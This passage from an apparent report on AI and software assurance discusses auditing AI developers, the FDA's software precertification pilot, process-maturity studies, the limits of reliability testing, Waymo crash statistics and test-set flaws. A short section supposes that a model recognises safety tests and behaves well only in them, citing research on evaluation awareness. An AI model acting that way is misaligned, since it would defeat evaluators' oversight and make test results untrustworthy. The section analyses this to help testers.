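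Auditors who take no fee from a company still depend on it for access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, and approves the staff. METR, unusually, acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its report. It let companies withdraw without public notice, challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A legal right of access would probably make auditors more independent than changing who pays them would.

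### Internal audit

A company can also employ its own auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit department, but most of the AI company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded don't mention one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how one could work.

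They distinguish three subjects for an audit: the model itself, including whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; and governance, such as who can stop a release. Findings about a model go out of date fastest and require the scarcest experts, while findings about governance last longest and cost least. By their figures, developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of models would miss at least two releases out of three, though an annual audit of governance might be enough.

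A company can run its audit department itself, hire an outside firm to run it, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a combination where a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The executive can show the outsiders ordinary documents and restrict the most sensitive technical material to a few trusted employees.

Internal auditors can work all year and may hear about a problem long before any outsider. Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to reassure the public, which seems right, since the board they report to is also responsible for the company's profits. An external auditor can still use their records to see which problems they reported and whether the board acted on them.

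### Secrecy and cost

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors see. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. An audit firm that works for several rivals could also carry ideas from one to another. In other industries, companies handle the same problem during a possible purchase by a competitor by letting a small team examine confidential files in a secure room or on monitored computers. Similar arrangements can work for AI companies.

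Publication is harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty. That is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, but it makes the auditor's independence more important.

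Rules about interviews can limit an auditor in the same way. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor should look for confirmation anyway, since employees can be mistaken. But some of the most valuable things employees say, such as that nobody reads the approvals, are hard to prove, and the company is unlikely to confirm them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

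For the largest companies, the audit fee is a smaller obstacle than the time engineers spend answering questions and finding records. For small companies, the fee may be decisive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they can't manage even an AAL-1 audit. A developer can reduce the work of an audit by keeping good records from the beginning. For example, an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report involved more than two dozen questions to the company, and a well-kept decision log could have shortened the time needed to answer them.

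## Whether a good process predicts a safe product

An auditor can establish that a developer did the work its records describe, but not that the work made the product safer. The committees behind process-based standards largely assume that it did, and they mainly cite industrial experience as the reason. Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA tried to go further with medical software. It wanted to review a company's software less closely if the company had earned its trust.

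### Appraising the company first

The FDA normally reviews devices one at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nothing comparable is on sale and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new category.

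Suppose a company makes an app that looks at a photograph of a mole and tells the user whether to see a doctor, and two years later makes another that examines rashes. Each time, it sends the FDA much the same explanation of how it writes, tests and updates software. Under precertification, the FDA would have assessed those methods once. For each new app, it would then have decided whether a review before sale was necessary, kept any review short, and monitored the app in use. Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019) describes two grades of certificate, one for companies with little or no experience of delivering software and a higher one for companies with a proven record.

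FDA's final report on the pilot, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), lists the premises behind the scheme, the first of which is that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate development processes results in safe and effective software. The pilot had no good way to test this premise.

More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more people or companies.

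#### What the appraisers looked at

The appraisals covered 12 elements. Some concerned the organisation, such as leadership, staff, transparency and the management of outside suppliers. Others concerned the work itself, such as requirements, risk management, change control, testing and maintenance. Each visit lasted three or four days and involved at least five kinds of expert, including a clinician and a software specialist (FDA, 2019). The company's staff showed how they had worked on particular products and which measurements they used to judge whether their methods were effective. When the pandemic stopped travel, the FDA tried collecting most of this evidence remotely. It found the remote appraisals useful, but considerably less deep than visits.

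The FDA learned more from these measurements, called key performance indicators, than from the company's procedures alone. It noticed three stages of maturity. At the first stage, the maker of the mole app might show that it follows its complaints procedure. At the second, it might show that it tracks complaints to watch for safety problems. At the third and most mature stage, it could show that it had used the figures to improve the product, for example by adding a focus check after a run of complaints about blurred photographs.

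The FDA collected about 250 indicators from the companies, public comments and published research. Many overlapped because companies used different names and formulas for much the same thing. The FDA sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, activation and use of the device, regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken anything else), releases, rollbacks to an earlier version, services and security. The formulas below are the FDA's examples, and the right-hand column gives one way each could mislead an appraiser.

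| Indicator | Formula | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | Complaints divided by units sold | A user whose melanoma the app missed doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about |
| Defect resolution success | Share of resolved defects that nobody has reopened | The score is perfect if nobody checks the repairs |
| Deployment failure rate | Number of failed releases in 30 days | A company that releases daily has more chances to fail than one that releases monthly |
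| User training completeness | Share of help-desk calls that result from poor training | Despite the name, a higher figure means worse training |

None of the nine categories covers how often the software gives the right medical answer. The FDA acknowledged in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) that it had found plenty of measures of usability and of how quickly companies dealt with safety risks, but had more trouble finding measures of health benefit.

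### What the pilot's tests found

The FDA first tried the scheme on submissions it had already reviewed. Its staff used their visits and public comments to write a mock appraisal summary, then combined it with extracts from the original submissions. Experienced reviewers then judged whether they could reach a decision from this shorter package. In 2019 the FDA reported that they generally could, and that the test had achieved its objectives.

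The FDA's 2022 account was less encouraging. By then it had concluded that an appraisal was useful to reviewers only as a bare statement that the company had its precertificate, which they would accept without looking further, or as a detailed report that they could study alongside the device. Summaries of intermediate length were least useful and raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. This is plausible, because a reviewer who reads that the maker of the mole app "tests thoroughly" will want to know what it tested and on which people.

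Neither of the two better forms is ideal. A bare statement saves the most time, but the reviewer has to trust the appraisal completely. A detailed report may take as much work to write as the software documents it would replace, as Lenz (2022) points out in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*.

The FDA also compared conventional reviews with mock reviews that withheld software documents. It found that reviewers differed in which of these documents they needed to reach a comparable result. The final report doesn't give the number of submissions or how often the two kinds of review disagreed, so it is hard to judge how closely the shorter reviews matched the conventional ones.

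For the prospective test, companies about to submit a device volunteered for an appraisal and a mock review, while the FDA used its ordinary review to decide whether they could sell it. Few suitable devices were available, and the agency concluded that this wasn't the best way to test the scheme.

The FDA's main conclusion was that appraising a company could not replace device-specific review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted more work done before naming any for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The maker of the mole app may be excellent at tracking changes and fixing defects and still have trained its model on very few photographs of dark skin. An appraiser might learn how the company usually chooses photographs, but somebody has to test this app to find out how often it misses melanomas on dark skin. The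 FDA still thought appraisals could cover what a company's products have in common, leaving reviewers free to concentrate on such questions.

### Which obstacles a new law could remove

Several of the pilot's difficulties were legal. The FDA couldn't require participants to supply anything beyond what existing law required. It could formally apply the scheme only to De Novo requests, which is why the pilot had so few devices. Each De Novo decision would also have created special rules for that type of device, and these would have bound every later maker of an equivalent device, even those that had never joined the pilot. The FDA therefore asked Congress for new powers. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority, and who felt vindicated.

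Even if Congress had fixed all of that, the scientific problems would have remained. The first appraisals had no criteria set in advance, so the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The companies' indicators were hard to compare. Most importantly, the FDA never checked whether companies with better appraisals had safer products. That would have required companies of varying quality, a rating for each, and a count of the wrong answers their products gave or the injuries they caused. The nine participating companies were a poor sample because they had all volunteered, and presumably each was confident enough to let a regulator examine it.

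The final report's conclusion about clinical review is important, but its list of 250 indicators that companies measure isn't evidence that any of them predicts safety. In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, posted to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2022) complained that the report seemed to contain no key findings. That is fair as a comment on the indicators but too harsh on the report as a whole.

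### What has followed

The FDA has not revived precertification. In October 2024 Jeff Shuren, who had long headed its device centre, urged lawmakers to allow a voluntary alternative pathway (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Shuren*). Silverman, who used to run the FDA's device compliance office, also argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for bringing the idea back with more support from Congress.

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical images, proposed a narrower version of the idea to the FDA. It asked the agency to exempt some radiology AI from the 510(k) process. A manufacturer that already held a clearance could have added new capabilities without another submission if it monitored the product after sale and met transparency and training requirements. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology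 AI devices*.

In Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA reasons that a clearance shows that one device met the standard, but not that the maker is good at the processes behind it, that the same processes would suit the next device, or that the maker would follow them again. For one type of device, every submission the FDA cleared over several years had first been put on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. In many cases the maker already had a similar product on the market.

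In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai replied that if every submission runs into trouble, the FDA should reconsider its requirements. The 100% rate is weaker evidence than either side suggests. It shows that experienced companies still made mistakes in testing, or at least ran tests that the FDA found inadequate. But because the rate is the same for everybody, it can't show whether experienced companies made fewer or less serious mistakes than newcomers.

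The FDA's latest proposal moves attention back to the product. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). One option is to assess a device's competence roughly as hospitals assess and credential clinicians, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This approach would examine the mole app itself, whereas precertification would have examined the company that made it.

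### Process maturity and defects

Software researchers have studied the link between process and quality since the 1990s. Many used the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which is related to the car industry's capability scale but older, and rates an organisation's software work from level 1 to level 5. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from one large IT firm and found that higher levels were associated with higher quality.

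However, a count of defects doesn't distinguish a misspelt menu from a crash, so Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) looked at severity in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* They studied 7,545 defects recorded during one company's work on a large inventory system. Over 20 years the company wrote 7.7 million lines of code and rose from level 1 to level 5. The developer and the customer checked each other's severity ratings, which is unusually careful for such data. About 60% of the defects were severe, meaning the program crashed or an important function failed.

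Each additional level lowered the chance that a given defect was severe by about 3 percentage points for defects found before delivery and 14 points for those found afterwards. The benefit depended heavily on the project. For defects found before delivery, their model gives these shares:

| Type of project | Severe at level 1 | Severe at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
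| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the requirements were ambiguous, the level made little difference. Harter and colleagues suggest that a disciplined process isn't much use to people who don't know what the software should do. This is worrying for AI components, because nobody can fully specify what a stop sign looks like. For defects found after delivery, though, a higher level helped about equally whether or not the requirements were clear.

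The study also measures the share of defects that were severe, which can fall even as the number of severe defects rises. For example, 90 severe defects out of 200 is a smaller share than 60 out of 100. This is less likely here because earlier research found that total defects also fall as maturity rises. The effect of time is harder to rule out, because the company's tools and testing methods must have changed over the 20 years along with its CMM level. The study did, however, find no significant effect from team experience or turnover. Finally, the defects were in an inventory system, where even severe ones seldom injure anybody.

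Harter and colleagues also describe a case at Hewlett-Packard that runs opposite to their own finding: an improvement programme helped, but it was much better at removing the less important defects. After nine years, overall defect density had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, but critical and serious defects had fallen only to two-fifths of theirs. If a product had started with 600 defects, 100 of them serious, it would have ended with 100, of which 40 were serious.

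Other studies don't settle the disagreement. Agrawal and Chari analysed 37 projects at four organisations and found that most of the factors thought to affect quality and effort mattered less at high maturity. All 37 projects were at level 5, so they had no projects at lower levels for comparison. Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of data from the systems-integration division of an IT company. The study of severity also used data from such a division, possibly the same one, so the two results may not be independent.

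### Aviation code and the accident record

Aviation should provide better evidence, because its software standard requires different amounts of work at different levels. In *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis — Lessons Learnt* (2001), German and Mooney reported on checks of aircraft software for Britain's Ministry of Defence, including programs for the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft. Analysts used static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it, on software already completed under DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard. They found no significant difference in quality between code for Level A, the strictest level, and code for Level B.

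This result, which people often cite against process standards, comes from a test of a fairly small difference, since Level A requires little more than Level B. Comparing Level A with Level D would have been much more informative about the value of the process as a whole. German wrote in 2003 that only about 1% of the anomalies found by such analyses had safety implications, so two sets of programs could have similar anomaly totals but quite different numbers of dangerous errors.

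The accident record looks more favorable to the standard. In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby observed that faulty software had not caused a fatal airliner crash, and took this as a sign that certification worked. But he thought nobody really knew why it worked. The reason might be the standard, or it might be cautious designs, long experience and the industry's safety culture. Practically every airliner's critical software goes through the same kind of certification, so there is no group of uncertified airliners for comparison.

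The incidents that did occur pointed to flawed requirements more than to bad code. In 2005 a Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up near Perth, Australia. One of its accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the software had been ignoring it ever since. When a second accelerometer failed, the software began using false readings from the first. Investigators found that the developers had tested the software against its requirements, which didn't include this combination of failures. Flawed requirements later proved fatal on the 737 MAX, where MCAS pushed the nose down much as its designers had specified. An accident record from before those crashes is therefore fair evidence that DO-178B's methods produce code that matches its requirements, but for a learned component, most of the difficulty lies in the requirements themselves.

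### The case for direct evidence

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by a US National Academies committee chaired by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, argued that developers should have to show directly that their software is dependable. They should state explicitly which properties the software must have and what they assume about its surroundings, and support those claims with evidence from testing and analysis of the product. They should also have the expertise to choose suitable methods, which regulators would not dictate.

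For the traffic-sign camera, a regulator who relied on prescribed process might ask whether two people had labelled every image. The committee would instead want a claim such as "on British roads, the camera reads a 30 sign as 80 less than once in 100,000 encounters", and evidence for it. Having two people label every image would be neither necessary nor sufficient to pass.

The committee reasoned partly that there was hardly any good data on software failures or on which development methods prevent them. A regulator who requires a method may therefore be burdening developers without knowing the benefit. The committee still thought a rigorous process was necessary to keep the evidence trustworthy, for instance by ensuring that the version a company tests is the version it sells.

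Supporters of prescription have several replies. In *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* (2011), Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues agree that evidence should concern the product, but want standards to specify which evidence to produce and how good it must be. If every developer builds its own argument, assessors have to judge each one from scratch and may do so inconsistently. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. She also asks for evidence that such arguments make systems safer than prescriptive rules do.

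The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 illustrates Leveson's warning. The aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the hazard. An official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for so long.

The committee has the stronger logical argument, since a claim about the product needs evidence about the product. But its critics are right that it had no comparative data for its own approach either. They also have a practical point that a weaker company, such as a start-up that has never built a safety component, will probably do better with a list of compulsory steps than if it has to devise its own argument. The list at least makes it harder to forget something that other engineers learned from an accident.

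### Evidence from machine learning

There is even less evidence on whether a good process predicts a safe product when the component is learned. The FDA's figure on radiology submissions is one of the few figures that connect a developer's record with the results of its next product, and it can't be used to tell good developers from bad ones.

There is better evidence that a faulty process makes test results misleading. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of data leakage, in which information that should have stayed out of training gets in. They found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than older statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. This is a strong reason for an assessor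 to check how a team separated its data. But a team can avoid leakage entirely and still build a poor model, in which case the test score will correctly show that the model is poor.

The study closest to a controlled experiment is by Srinivasan and colleagues, who gave teams of AI agents a sepsis task, changed only how the teams worked, and measured the effect on the program they produced. Putting one agent in charge of safety improved the program. But the developers were AI agents, so the result may not hold for teams of people.

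Researchers could run a similar experiment on learned components, since training 40 sign-reading models costs far less than building 40 aircraft. They could give 40 teams the same unlabelled images, have a random half follow a standard's rules on labelling and data management, and test every model on signs that no team had seen. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for a safety component. A trial of this size could probably show whether the rules reduce common errors. But if a typical model misread a 30 sign as 80 only once in 100,000 signs, a test of 10,000 signs would usually find no such error in either group.

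## What testing the finished component can show

Engineers can calculate how much testing they would need to rule out failures of a given rarity, and for the rarest failures it is far more than anyone can do.

### How long a clean test must run

Assume that a component fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT), which means e raised to the power −λT. A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out the possibility that the rate is really λ or higher and the component was lucky. For confidence C, the chance of such luck must be at most 1 − C, so the test has to last

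T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is below a given limit, a test without failures must last about three times the average time between failures at that limit, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, one unit would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand units running together would still need 342 years, and a single failure would increase the required time by more than half. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, where these times are longest, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

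Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined possible ways around the limit. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program failed less than once in a billion ten-hour flights, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

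Another way was to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers can check whether very reliable versions fail independently only by waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

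Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report data from one command-and-control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. The faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. They also calculated that when a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, a tester who knows nothing else about it should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000.

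They found that a good track record has similar limits. If a development method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed on the next, which is much too low for a safety-critical system.

These arguments show that testing can't establish that such software is safe enough, not that the software is unsafe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their 1993 work proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, though engineers sometimes cite it for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do.

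### The record of a driverless fleet

Fatal road accidents are common enough that showing a low rate of them takes less testing than it does for rarer failures. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the rate on American roads, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2016, when the paper was published, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

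Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its detailed figures to the end of March cover 220.6 million miles in five urban areas. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
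|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 50 | About 3 | 94% |
| An airbag going off | About 371 | About 66 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 863 | About 156 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in those places. Even the smallest numbers are convincing. Waymo may have been lucky to have only three serious crashes, but the 95% confidence interval for its true average extends only to about nine, less than a fifth of 50. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the reduction in serious crashes was 95% in the September update.

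An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Of the four cities studied, Waymo did worse than human drivers only in Austin, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports. Waymo had driven few driverless miles there by 2024, so that result may well be due to chance.

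The mileage doesn't yet support a similar claim about deaths. The total is slightly below 275 million miles, and it includes at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo wasn't to blame, but the national death rate counts crashes regardless of fault. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.

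Even 271 million miles of driving is far too little to confirm very low failure rates. At an average of 20 mph, that distance takes about 13.6 million hours. If a kind of failure never occurred in that time, the record would show only that it happens less than about twice per 10 million hours. A target of one failure per billion hours is more than 200 times stricter.

Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that its cities have no significant snow, so their record provides little evidence about a Norwegian winter. The record also describes whole vehicles, so a camera could misread many signs without causing a crash if the map supplied the correct speed limit. A company gets this evidence only after release. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready.

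### From hours to images

For a test set, we count images instead of hours. The auditor's formula for a clean sample, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies again, where *p* is the share of signs that the model misreads. Setting it to 5% shows that if the model makes no errors on *n* images, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

A perfect score on 10,000 images therefore supports a claim that the true error rate is at most about 0.03%. The traffic-sign camera made 12 errors in 10,000, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%. To show that it reads a 30 sign as 80 less than once in 100,000 encounters, the supplier would need about 300,000 images of 30 signs without that mistake.

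A system usually processes several images of each sign, so its developers also have to work out how errors on single images combine. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a component that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Under the safety analysis, the component may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. It processes 12 frames and reports a sign if it detects one in at least 6.

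Suppose the model misses the sign in 10% of frames, and the component misses the sign when the model misses it in seven or more of the 12 frames. If the model's misses are independent, the component will miss only about one sign in 20,000, so a fairly unreliable model can meet the target. Pai calculates that a test of the model would need at least 26,393 independent images. But the 12 frames are only moments apart, so a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, where all 12 frames succeed or fail together, the component misses one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as many as if the misses were independent.

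### What has to be true of the images

Test images are often related in the same way. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp et al., 2012) describes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset with 30 frames of each physical sign, taken as a car drove towards it. Its test set contains 12,630 images but only 421 signs. A model that made no errors on the test set would appear to have an error rate below 0.024%. If the model classifies the frames of each sign either all correctly or all incorrectly, the correct limit is about 0.7%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, but the tester can't work out where from the number of images.

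The test images must also match the conditions in which the component will work. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original collection method as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, a drop the researchers attributed to slightly harder images. Since scores can fall this much even when people try to reproduce a test set, a supplier shouldn't assume that its test images match the road conditions its component will face next winter.

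The measured error rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. If the camera misreads 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 5% in heavy rain, a test set with 1% heavy rain gives an error rate of about 0.15%. On roads where it rains heavily 10% of the time, the rate is 0.59%. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, recommend keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. Trying this on a model that detects people and vehicles revealed weaknesses that a single overall rate had hidden. However, each estimate then has less data. Ten thousand error-free images divided equally among eight combinations can only support a claim that the error rate for each is below 0.24%.

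Wrong labels cause a different problem. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. They found 15 wrong labels even in MNIST, a well-known set of 10,000 handwritten digits, so a model could get a perfect score on it only by giving 15 wrong answers. The camera's 12 recorded errors are fewer than that, so its supplier can't rely on the figure until somebody has checked the labels, including those that match the camera's output.

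Finally, the developers must not have used the test images. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two popular collections of small photographs, had a near-duplicate in the training set. A model can classify these images correctly by memorizing the near-duplicates. The supplier can search its own data for them, but an outsider who has only the test images can't.

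### Retraining and simulation

Test results apply to the version that the developer tested. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo has changed its software many times over its 271 million miles, so its record is good evidence about its cars in general but weaker evidence about the current version.

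Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a bug can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. This applies strongly to retraining. In ordinary software, an engineer can often see which functions a change affects, but retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a camera retrained to read snowy signs may start to misread signs at dusk. Total errors might fall from 12 to 10 even if 7 of those 10 are on signs that the old model read correctly.

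The supplier can rerun its test set on a new model within hours, but it can't repeat a year of driving that quickly. If it releases a new model every month to 3,000 test cars that each drive 10 hours a day, each version gets about 900,000 hours of driving. If no failures occur in that time, the results support a claim of at most about 3 failures per million hours, and the count restarts with the next release.

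Simulation can provide many more hours of testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their target in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. An emergency shutdown system might receive inputs almost that rarely, but a camera that processes ten frames a second receives far too many for this to work. Computers have become much faster since then, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They thought the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the means of judging which answers are correct.

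For images, simulation partly solves the second problem, because a program that places a stop sign in a scene can record the sign's location. Simulation can also show a child running into the road a million times with small variations, which no road test could do. But the simulated scenes have to include what causes real failures. If road salt on the lens blocks the camera's view once in a million hours and the simulator doesn't include salt, a billion hours of simulation without a failure provide no evidence about that problem. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for proving that a failure rate is low.

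### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the component behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and switched on full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but a general-purpose AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

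A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and testers can't easily rule this out. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests, but recognises 90% of them and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The testers don't know which 300 they are, or that there are so few. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises them all. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and can compare the results with the model's behaviour after release.

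A small network that only reads signs is much less likely to have this problem. It gives the same answer to the same image in the laboratory and on the road, though a test set with unusually clean images would still mislead the tester.

### What a test can find

Despite these limits, testing has an advantage over process evidence because the tester observes the component itself. A clean test can support only a modest claim, but a single failure, such as the camera reading a 30 sign as 80, proves that the component can fail, regardless of how many reviews were signed.

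Testing can also reveal a mistake that nobody thought to guard against. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network ranked them correctly about 93% of the time for new patients from the same two systems, but only about 82% of the time for patients from a third. Further tests showed that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two original systems, so recognising the system would help a network predict pneumonia. An assessor who had confirmed from the records that no patient was in both the training set and the test set would still have had no reason to suspect this problem.

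## Combining process evidence with test results

An assessor with both the pneumonia network's patient records and its results from a third hospital system would still have to decide what conclusion they support together. Engineers can write an argument that states what each item of evidence supports, or they can express the evidence as probabilities and combine them mathematically.

### Giving process evidence a job

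An argument from process can be as simple as saying that a component needs SIL 3 and the developer followed the rules for SIL 3, so the component is good enough. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, objected in 2007 that such an argument doesn't connect the rules to any particular claim about the product. For example, a review of the braking code and a review of the user manual may both count towards the same integrity level, though the manual has little to do with whether the car stops.

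Habli and Kelly wanted product evidence to support claims about the product, and process evidence to justify trusting that product evidence. For the traffic-sign camera, a labelling review shows that the labels in the test set are probably right, which is a reason to believe the test score, but it doesn't show that the camera is safe. They didn't think this made process evidence less important, because a careless process can spoil test results that look excellent.

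Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, put more weight on the product. They start from the example of a baby walker, which inspectors certify with precisely defined tests that have measurable outcomes, and argue that software needs the same focus. But a camera that must read signs on every British road has no comparably short list of tests. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, prefers to combine an assurance argument with standards compliance, because relying on the argument alone ignores the experience that went into the standards.

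#### A separate argument for confidence

If engineers put all their evidence into one argument, a reader may not be able to tell whether a paragraph about staff training is meant to show that the camera is safe or that its labels can be trusted. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues therefore split the argument in two. The safety argument concerns the system and its hazards, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument's structure and evidence. Holloway and Graydon found much the same division implicit in the aviation standard.

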